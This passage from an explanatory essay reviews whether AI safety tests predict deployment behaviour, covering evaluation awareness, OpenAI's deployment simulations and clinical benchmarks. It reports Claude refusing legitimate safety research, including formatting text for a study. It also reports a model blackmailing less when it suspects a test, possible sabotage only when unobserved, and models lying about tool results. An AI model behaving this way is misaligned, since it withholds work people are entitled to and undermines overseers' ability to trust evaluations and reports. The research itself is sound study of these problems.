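That is about 59 of 107 runs against 21 of 324, too large a difference to be chance. But the runs were grouped by what the model wrote about the scenario, not at random, so the comparison is like one between patients who chose to take a drug and patients who chose not to. In some runs the model may have treated every email as genuine, which could have led it both to call the scenario real and to treat the threat as urgent. In others it may have already been inclined towards blackmail and found reasons to call the scenario real. Either way, convincing the model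 that the scenario was real in all 500 runs would not necessarily have raised the blackmail rate to 55.1%. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision.

The effect of the added instruction is better evidence than the split, because the researchers chose which runs included it. Even if Claude had blackmailed in all 69 runs where it took no position, the overall rate with the instruction would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without it. If the scenario was otherwise the same, raising the possibility of a test greatly reduced blackmail, although some of the reduction may have come because the instruction made the model stop and think.

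In a 2026 experiment, researchers inserted a remark about being tested into the reasoning of eight open models, then let the models continue. The questions covered safety, moral dilemmas and politics. A remark inserted a third of the way through the reasoning hardly changed the answers, compared with an unrelated remark in the same place. A remark at the start moved answers to political questions 11 points towards taking no side. A model may therefore have largely settled on its answer before it mentions a test. However, these models seldom misbehaved anyway, so there was little room for their behaviour to improve.

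Anthropic says its study may underestimate how often models would misbehave in a more realistic setting. But it also says the scenario may have encouraged blackmail by leaving the model few alternatives and putting all the important facts close together. A more realistic scenario could therefore raise or lower the rate.

### Can researchers make a test look like real work?

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the signs of a test rather than measure their effect. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They gave a model the role of research assistant at an AI company and opportunities to sabotage safety research.

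The team began with Petri, an open tool in which a second AI model plays the user and invents the results of any commands. Its scenarios often contained implausible tools and obviously fake results, so the team built a more realistic version that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. To test this version, they summarised tasks from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code and had the simulation recreate them. Because the real and simulated tasks covered the same subjects, models could not use the subject to tell which were simulated.

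When Souly and colleagues showed models one real and one simulated transcript, the best model identified the simulated one 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. That is a good result for the simulation if those scores were only slightly below 50%. A model that chose wrongly every time would be telling the transcripts apart perfectly but reversing the labels.

The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise. Models often noted in their reasoning that the situation was more sensitive than ordinary coding work, and concluded that it was a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario looked. Imitating Claude Code more closely would therefore not make an unusual task more plausible.

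Souly and colleagues argue that the tests can still represent deployment if a model would be just as suspicious of a sensitive task there, because the two shares in the gap formula would then be equal. The argument is sound, but it assumes that real sensitive tasks look as suspicious as invented ones. Real tasks might soon look routine in a company that used a model for safety research every day.

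The researchers found no confirmed sabotage in the four models they tested. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that it would not be caught.

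In the tests, both Claude models often refused to help with safety research they described as inappropriate, and staff twice met the same behaviour in their own work. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text for the study itself, objecting to research that involved deception. The two incidents are anecdotal, but they give the test finding some support because the refusals affected real work.

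### What do developers report?

In its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats evaluation awareness as a growing problem. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being in a test significantly more than earlier models did. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, it reported that evaluation awareness is significant and that the model does not always put it into words. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often.

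On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The card also covers what OpenAI calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. This is broader than recognising a test, because a model could reason about grades without considering whether its users are real.

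Apollo Research also tested GPT-6 Astra and found higher rates of evaluation awareness. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". That conclusion is reasonable when a model often recognises tests and nobody knows how much this changes its behaviour. It is also awkward for OpenAI, which now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use a model like Astra, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

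## Do tests predict how often an AI model misbehaves in deployment?

Instead of inventing realistic cases, a developer can test a new model on conversations that real users have already had with an older one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It resembles the arthritis forms, on which doctors judged real patients again from their recorded facts, except that a different decision maker gives the second answer.

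The main study of the method is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at OpenAI and tested its models, so the company had an interest in the result. Outsiders can't check the result because the conversations are private.

### How the simulation works

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
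2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another AI model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
5. After release, the same grader marks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

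For instance, if the grader flags hateful content in 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is that 20 of every 100,000 real replies will contain it.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model hadn't done.

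Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but both can contain the same error. If the grader misses half of all lies, a forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while both are half the true rate.

### Did the simulation predict which problems would grow?

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common. They compared it with a set of deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses before launches. These are real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. They cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three releases after GPT-5 gave 27 changes to predict.

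In 13 of the 27, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). When the researchers also counted the kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five changes. Three were in extremist content, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. The other two were in help with violent crime. Five changes in two categories are weak evidence that simulation is generally better, but they do show that difficult prompts can't detect a change in behaviour that none of them triggers. In the 14 cases where the rate moved less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult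 prompts 9 times, about as often as chance.

Developers can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so they need to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Based on the published, rounded rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least that size 12 times and got the direction right in 10. This result is still good, and it is more useful than the 92% figure.

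The simulation did this well partly because the researchers compared one simulation with another. For GPT-5.2, the simulation put harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 56.0. If the simulation underestimates two models' rates by the same proportion, it can still show which model is worse.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence

Williams and colleagues also compared the predicted rates with the real ones for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three models. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 is as large as the step from 10 to 100.

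Almost any sensible forecast would achieve a high correlation here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the grader flagged fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in fewer than 5. A forecaster who knew only that models fabricate facts much more often than they produce extremist content would achieve most of the 0.91 correlation.

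The simplest forecast of this kind is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Based on the published rates, GPT-5.4's actual rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with the older GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts for all the models had a median error of 1.5-fold. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold for GPT-5.4.

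Predicting how much each rate would change is a harder test. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the correlation between the predicted and real changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is about 0.39, again on a logarithmic scale, or about 0.73 without the single worst forecast. Both figures are somewhat too high, because any error in the measured rate for GPT-5.2 affects the predicted and real changes alike. The simulation probably contains information about changes, but much less than 0.91 suggests.

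| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Flagged replies per 100,000, for six of the 20 kinds*

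The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But the simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and it rose instead.

### Did it beat assuming no change?

The researchers registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average. The results provide no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66), but 20 categories are too few to rule that out.

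The result depends partly on the scoring rule, which measures how surprising the real count would be to someone who believed the forecast. For rare events, the penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately:

penalty = q × ln(q/p) − (q − p)

Here p is the forecast rate, q is the real rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. With rates per 100,000, the forecast for fabricated facts gets a penalty of 322.3 × ln(322.3/127.2) − 195.1, or about 105, and the forecast for calculator hacking gets about 73. The 2.5-fold error in the more common behaviour therefore gets a larger penalty than the 21-fold error in the rarer one. This weighting is reasonable if every flagged reply matters equally, but not if the rarer behaviour is much more dangerous.

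Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed substantially. Its multiplicative error was smaller than that of assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate moved by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 where it moved less. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less than that in the second.

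The simulation's estimates were closer to the real rate than forecasts from the difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content. The researchers made those forecasts by fitting a line relating earlier models' scores on the prompts to those models' real rates. Each line was fitted to only three earlier models, so the forecasts were a fairly weak baseline.

Both results changed in strength as the researchers revised their work. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found and corrected two errors in the baseline figures.

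| Version of the analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, with real rates unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing real rates | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is no reason to suspect that Williams and colleagues chose them to help their case. One changed a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7. Even so, the only forecasts they made entirely before release didn't significantly beat either alternative, and they say that the final result against the difficult prompts is not confirmatory.

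### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had carried out a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, and the rate rose instead.

To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own deployment. This let them split each error in two:

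forecast / real rate = mix error × environment error

The mix error is the forecast divided by the rate in this second simulation. It shows the effect of using conversations with GPT-5.2, whose users may have asked for different things. The environment error is the rate in the second simulation divided by the real rate. Both rates come from the same model and the same source of conversations, so this error shows how far the simulator itself distorts behaviour.

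The two errors can cancel. If the forecast is 10, the second simulation gives 20 and the real rate is 10, each error is twofold but the forecast is right. The errors didn't cancel for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues calculate that their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking (21 divided by 2.5).

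The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the simulated model on different software from what real users get, which they say they have since fixed. This is plausible because the behaviour depends on how a browsing tool responds. A developer can look for this kind of error before a release by having the old model continue its own conversations and comparing how often the behaviour appears with its known rate in real use. But that check may miss a fault that affects only the new model, for example because the new model uses a tool more often.

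Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit can discover new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that auditing a simulation of that model would have revealed it before release. But they ran the audit after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common, so this one success can't show how often the audit would miss something subtler.

### When users change what they ask

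A forecast also goes wrong if people use the new model differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 ordinary chat replies and 200 of every 100,000 replies that use tools. If 10% of replies use tools, the overall rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 per 100,000. If a better model has the same two rates but leads people to use tools for 30% of replies, the overall rate rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 67 per 100,000.

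Simulation keeps the natural mix of conversations, as a representative design does, so it can estimate the average rate of misbehaviour across that mix. It doesn't show which features of a conversation lead to misbehaviour. Two models could have the same rate for quite different reasons, and their rates could then diverge when users' habits change.

For GPT-5.4, the mix caused smaller errors than the environment did. But Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to its instructions and settings while a model was in use. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would improve the forecasts. This wouldn't help if a new model came with new tools, since no earlier conversation would include them.

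The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model or how the conversation would continue. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Do simulated conversations look like tests?

The simulation's clearest success was that its conversations rarely looked like tests. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI's announcement, 5.1% of simulated ones. For traditional tests, which covered scheming, cheating, programming and mathematics, the figure was 98.9% to 100% for every type. GPT-5.2 mostly recognised these tests by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

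Under the gap formula in the previous section, shares as close as 5.1% and 5.4% produce almost no gap. If treating a case as a test made a model 20 points more likely to refuse harmful requests, a traditional test would overstate its refusal rate by about 19 points (0.935 × 20). The simulation would be off by less than 0.1 points.

The model's unprompted writing supports the same conclusion. Its reasoning referred to oversight or grading in 62% to 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of those test runs and 0.018% of real conversations. The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

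One reason for caution is that GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations in this experiment, whereas in a forecast the new model continues conversations in which an older one wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies affects how test-like a conversation seems, so a new model might notice the change of style. The results for GPT-5.4 are reassuring on this point. The simulation predicted that the model would mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and it did so in 2.2.

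The other reason is that an average over ordinary conversations may hide a difference in the few that matter for safety. A reader of a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked which situations make a model suspect a test, and whether safety researchers care about the same ones. One reply named tool errors and files that change unexpectedly, which occur in both real and simulated use, but didn't settle whether the two sets of situations overlap. If misbehaviour is concentrated in conversations that look suspicious only in the simulation, the problem won't be visible in the overall rates, which nearly match at 5.1% and 5.4%.

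### Simulating an agent's tools

Ordinary chat is easier to simulate than the work of a programming agent, which may read files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. Each result depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. Developers can't let an untested model act on the real systems during a simulation, because it could cause the damage the simulation was meant to predict.

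Williams and colleagues had another AI model invent the results of the tool calls instead. They worked from about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's programming agent. To make the results realistic, they gave this model the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some network services.

The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same piece of work and asked which was real. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so it may have been poor at noticing its own mistakes. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions for both roles over eight rounds, so a judge not used in that process would be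 a stronger test.

If a command failed in the original run but the simulator returns a success, the transcript may look natural, but the model can't misbehave in response to the failure. Comparing rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real runs is therefore better evidence than asking a judge whether the transcripts look realistic. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in the simulator, its rates were similar to the real ones. This is evidence that the simulator is faithful, but it doesn't test whether the simulator can forecast a new model's behaviour.

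OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a forecast made this way, which predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several respects, nearly always in minor ways. Some of the increase came from GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, or changing code when the user had only asked a question. Neither model's misbehavior in the simulations reached the highest of the four severity levels.

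### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Independent researchers, who don't have ChatGPT's records, can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three of the newer models continue 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the results were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

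WildChat was less good at comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. This modest figure is the more relevant one for someone choosing between models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the work to five OpenAI models. The forecasts correlated 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within about 11-fold of the real rate. Mixing common and rare kinds of misbehaviour inflates the correlation. When the models were ranked separately for each kind, the predicted and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so forecasts from WildChat do reflect differences between models.

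It did much worse on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to using tools, such as lying about the tools' results, with errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat has few conversations that resemble current work with agents. About two thirds of those the researchers sampled had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from an honest mistake. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

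Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, the tool that invents whole scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973. This is striking because Petri tests for rare and serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists largely of everyday requests.

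But two tests can agree without either predicting deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may measure general quality, with Petri's overall score depending largely on common faults such as making things up. Newer models also tend to rank higher on both tests, which alone could produce much of the agreement. The comparison included no real rates for the other companies' models, so it can't show which explanation is right.

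### Invented questions and real ones

A study of programming advice shows how much the source of the questions can matter. When AI models write code, they sometimes tell the user to install a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then publish a harmful package under the invented name and wait for people to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often this happens by giving five models about 40,000 programming questions each. About half came from two sets of questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and the rest came from two sets written by an AI model.

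| Model | Stack Overflow questions | AI-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.5% and 1.8% | 5.4% and 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% and 2.6% | 4.6% and 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% and 3.5% | 3.8% and 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% and 3.0% | 5.4% and 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.7% and 4.2% | 5.0% and 5.7% |

*Share of package names that didn't exist, for each set of questions, rounded*

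Every model invented more packages in response to the AI-written questions, so a test that used only those would have overstated how often models do this on real ones. The models' ranking also changed, so correcting the average wouldn't be enough, and a company that chose a model by the AI-written questions would have rejected the one that did best on real ones. That model, GPT-5.4-mini, had the lowest rates on the programmers' own questions, but on the AI-written ones it had the highest rate in one set and tied for the highest in the other.

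Part of that reversal may come from refusals. GPT-5.4-mini declined or gave no usable code for 32% of the questions, and Churilov counted invented names only in the answers it gave. If it skipped more of the difficult questions from Stack Overflow than of the AI-written ones, its low rates on the Stack Overflow questions would be misleading. Churilov also ran it with minimal reasoning to save money.

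Stack Overflow questions are also only a proxy for deployment. Churilov suggests that the rates on them are lower bounds for real use, because the models' training data may have included these questions and models may handle familiar material better. But people now often use agents that can check whether a package exists, which could make the real rate lower. In the study, the source of the questions affected both the rates and the ranking, but without rates from deployment, we can't tell which set of questions predicts them better.

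### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated forecasts. In April 2026 it called those for GPT-5.5 experimental and warned that they sometimes contained significant biases. It also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none, possibly more often for one model than for the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes its forecasts by comparing one simulation with another, so that any constant bias cancels out. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. The only statistically significant changes it predicts are a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in unsafe responses about mental health. However, the threshold for significance was loose enough that about one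 category in ten would meet it by chance even if nothing had changed.

OpenAI also reports a median simulation error of 1.2-fold, measured by having GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations. This suggests that the simulator has improved since GPT-5.4. It isn't comparable with the 1.5-fold error of the earlier forecasts, because it covers only the environment error and not errors from a changing mix of conversations.

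By then GPT-5.5 had been in use for more than two months, long enough to check the forecasts made for it. OpenAI decided it couldn't check them fairly because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. GPT-5.4 was therefore still the only model for which OpenAI had compared forecasts with real rates that the forecasters hadn't yet seen. No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison for any developer's models. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future system cards.

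## Do AI models judge written patients and job applicants as they judge real ones?

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it has records of what its users and its model wrote. Outside researchers who study medical or hiring decisions seldom have such records, so they use hospital records and real CVs. These are reconstructed cases. A nurse or doctor has already chosen which facts to write in a hospital record, so a test on those records is closer to the rheumatologists' forms than to a clinic.

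A model may do worse on real patient records than on invented cases because the records are harder, in which case doctors should do worse on them too. It may also lean towards a different answer on real records, for instance by calling every illness less urgent, or it may give the findings different weights. Most medical tests of AI models only count correct answers, which makes these explanations hard to tell apart.

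### Published puzzles and emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (*Superhuman performance of a large language model*, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models on written and real cases. The written cases included 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An early version, o1-preview, listed the correct diagnosis among its suggestions for 78.3% of these puzzles.

The real cases were a random sample of emergency patients whom a Boston hospital later admitted. At each of three stages, the finished version of o1 and two experienced physicians each suggested up to five diagnoses from the patient's record up to that point. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told their source. When asked to guess who had produced a list, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

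| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, seen by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Share of 79 patients for whom the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it*

The version published in *Science* in April 2026 has 76 patients and similar figures on arrival (67% against 55% and 50%), according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says his big conclusion is that the model works with the messy data of an emergency department. The table supports him on accuracy, but o1 beat the better physician by only nine patients on arrival and three on admission,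 which could be due to chance.

The 78.3% and the 65.8% don't show that the model judges puzzles and patients in the same way, because they come from different versions of the model and different illnesses. Journal puzzles tend to involve rare diseases but supply all the important facts, while a patient who has just arrived may have a common disease and a record of only a few lines. These differences could largely cancel out.

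Doctors' scores could show how much harder one set is, if the same doctors answered both:

unexplained fall = (model's written score − model's real score) − (doctors' written score − doctors' real score)

Suppose a model falls from 90% on written cases to 70% on real ones, and doctors fall from 80% to 65%. The greater difficulty of the real cases would account for about 15 points of the model's fall, leaving five unexplained. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with doctors on other written cases. On five cases about managing patients, its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference works. But different doctors answered those cases, and the graders awarded points for many parts of each answer, so the scores can't be used in this calculation.

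The hospital records also contained other people's conclusions, including the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and, in later notes, the doctors' reasoning and plans. A model could score well by repeating them, just as a general practitioner could repeat a diagnosis after reading their own description of an eardrum. The comparison with the two physicians is fair because they read the same notes, but some of the improvement between arrival and admission may have come from the treating doctors' notes.

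Gustavo Carneiro, quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing, also quoted there, objected that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong, which is where a difference in policy would be most likely to show.

AI models have also outperformed doctors outside Boston. *Performance evaluation of large language models* reports that DeepSeek-V3 correctly diagnosed 90.0% of 154 emergency patients at a Chinese university hospital and GPT-4o 86.0%, compared with 77.5% for junior emergency doctors.

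### When the real cases are harder

Other researchers have found that models do much worse on real cases. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), most models averaged over 50% on exam-style cases when they had to ask for information, but the average was below 35% on published case reports. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 20 points. The paper attributes the difference to exam cases having standard descriptions and little irrelevant detail. That may be part of the reason, but doctors usually publish a case because it was unusual, so a doctor would probably do worse on case reports too.

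*ClinEdge* (2026) shows how far selecting hard cases can lower a score. Medical professionals picked 32 real cases, each with a feature they expected to defeat a system that only matches patterns, and the systems also had to read the scans. The best of the seven systems passed eight cases. Although the patients were real, this result doesn't estimate how often the systems would fail on ordinary patients. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) includes both standardised and real-record scenarios, but acknowledges that the two sets differ in clinical content and that no physicians took the test.

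### Who gathers the facts?

Using the same patients in every condition removes this problem. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the records of 2,400 patients who had appendicitis or one of three other abdominal illnesses. Rules about the data prevented them from using GPT-4, so they tested Llama 2 and models built on it, some of which had matched ChatGPT on medical licensing exams. When given all the information on 80 of the patients, the models scored on average 16 to 25 points below four hospital doctors.

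Three of the models also had to ask for examinations, blood tests and scans themselves, and their accuracy on the full set fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. The basic Llama 2 model fell from 58.8% to 45.5%. The patients were the same, so the fall wasn't due to harder cases. The models often failed to ask for information they needed, and one requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients. A written case that lists every finding can't reveal this fault, just as the rheumatologists' forms couldn't show whether a doctor would overlook stiff wrists.

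Hager and colleagues then gave the models all the information but changed its order. On pancreatitis, the basic model's accuracy varied by up to 18 points. Since the facts hadn't changed, the model must have used them differently. This is stronger evidence of changed cue weights than a fall in accuracy between two sets of patients, though it doesn't show which findings gained or lost weight. The same model also scored 21.6 points higher on pancreatitis when it received only the patient's history and laboratory results than when it received all the information.

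These models are now far out of date. In Brodeur's study, o1 improved as the records grew longer, although the longer records also contained more of the doctors' conclusions. But even recent models do worse on the early part of a case. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard vignettes in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. The models were consistently weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and better at making the final one. A vignette that supplies every test result and asks only for the final diagnosis therefore doesn't test what models do worst.

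### When a patient describes the symptoms

Members of the public don't give a chatbot a doctor's notes. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this matters with 1,298 people in Britain and ten medical scenarios. Each participant imagined being the patient in a scenario, then had to name a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control group, any source they liked.

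When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

The scenarios were identical, and the models may have kept the same policies. People often left out important facts, and even a model that weights chest pain correctly can't take it into account if nobody mentions it. People also failed to take up correct suggestions. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as the participants did in their final answers. Roughly half the fall therefore happened before the model gave its suggestions and half afterwards.

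The participants weren't ill, which limits the study. Someone with real chest pain can answer a follow-up question about it, while a participant knows only what the scenario says. But a frightened patient may describe symptoms less clearly than someone reading from a page.

Bean's team also replaced the participants with AI models playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, so a developer who tested a chatbot only on them would have greatly overestimated how much it helped the public.

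A study outside medicine suggests why simulated users do better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. If simulated patients likewise volunteer every symptom, a chatbot has little left to find out.

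The error varies between tasks, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users understated an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of that pattern could be luck, because if each task had only a few simulated attempts, the most extreme results would tend to move towards the average when anyone else tried the same tasks.

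The way a patient speaks may affect a model's accuracy even when no facts are missing. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used an AI model to retell 1,000 exam vignettes in three voices, one clinical, one marked by worries about money and work, and one marked by family and tradition. Another model checked that the retellings kept every original fact. The tested models were less accurate when the patient was speaking. But the retellings also differed in length and sometimes added details, so the loss can't be attributed to tone alone.

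### The same patient, a less urgent answer

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a changed level. It gave 12 models the same 527 cases, drawn from vignettes, online posts and other sources, in two formats. In one, the model chose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 48 hours and going to an emergency department. In the other, it replied as it would in a conversation, and a separate model judged which of the four options the reply recommended.

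| | Right level of care | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, choosing a category | 70.6% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
| Average of 12 models, in conversation | 71.5% | 4.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4, choosing a category | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4, in conversation | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |

*Averages calculated from the published results for each model*

Accuracy hardly changed on average, and for GPT-5.4 it didn't change at all. But all 12 models became less likely to recommend care that was too urgent and more likely to recommend care that wasn't urgent enough. Someone who tested GPT-5.4 only with the four categories would expect it to err mostly on the side of caution, but in conversation it errs mostly by recommending care that isn't urgent enough.

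The shift towards too little urgency was larger for the more serious cases. The models might also have given serious symptoms less weight, but an equal push towards less urgency in every case would produce the same pattern. A model has more room to underestimate the urgency of a serious case, and it can't underestimate the urgency of a patient who should stay at home.

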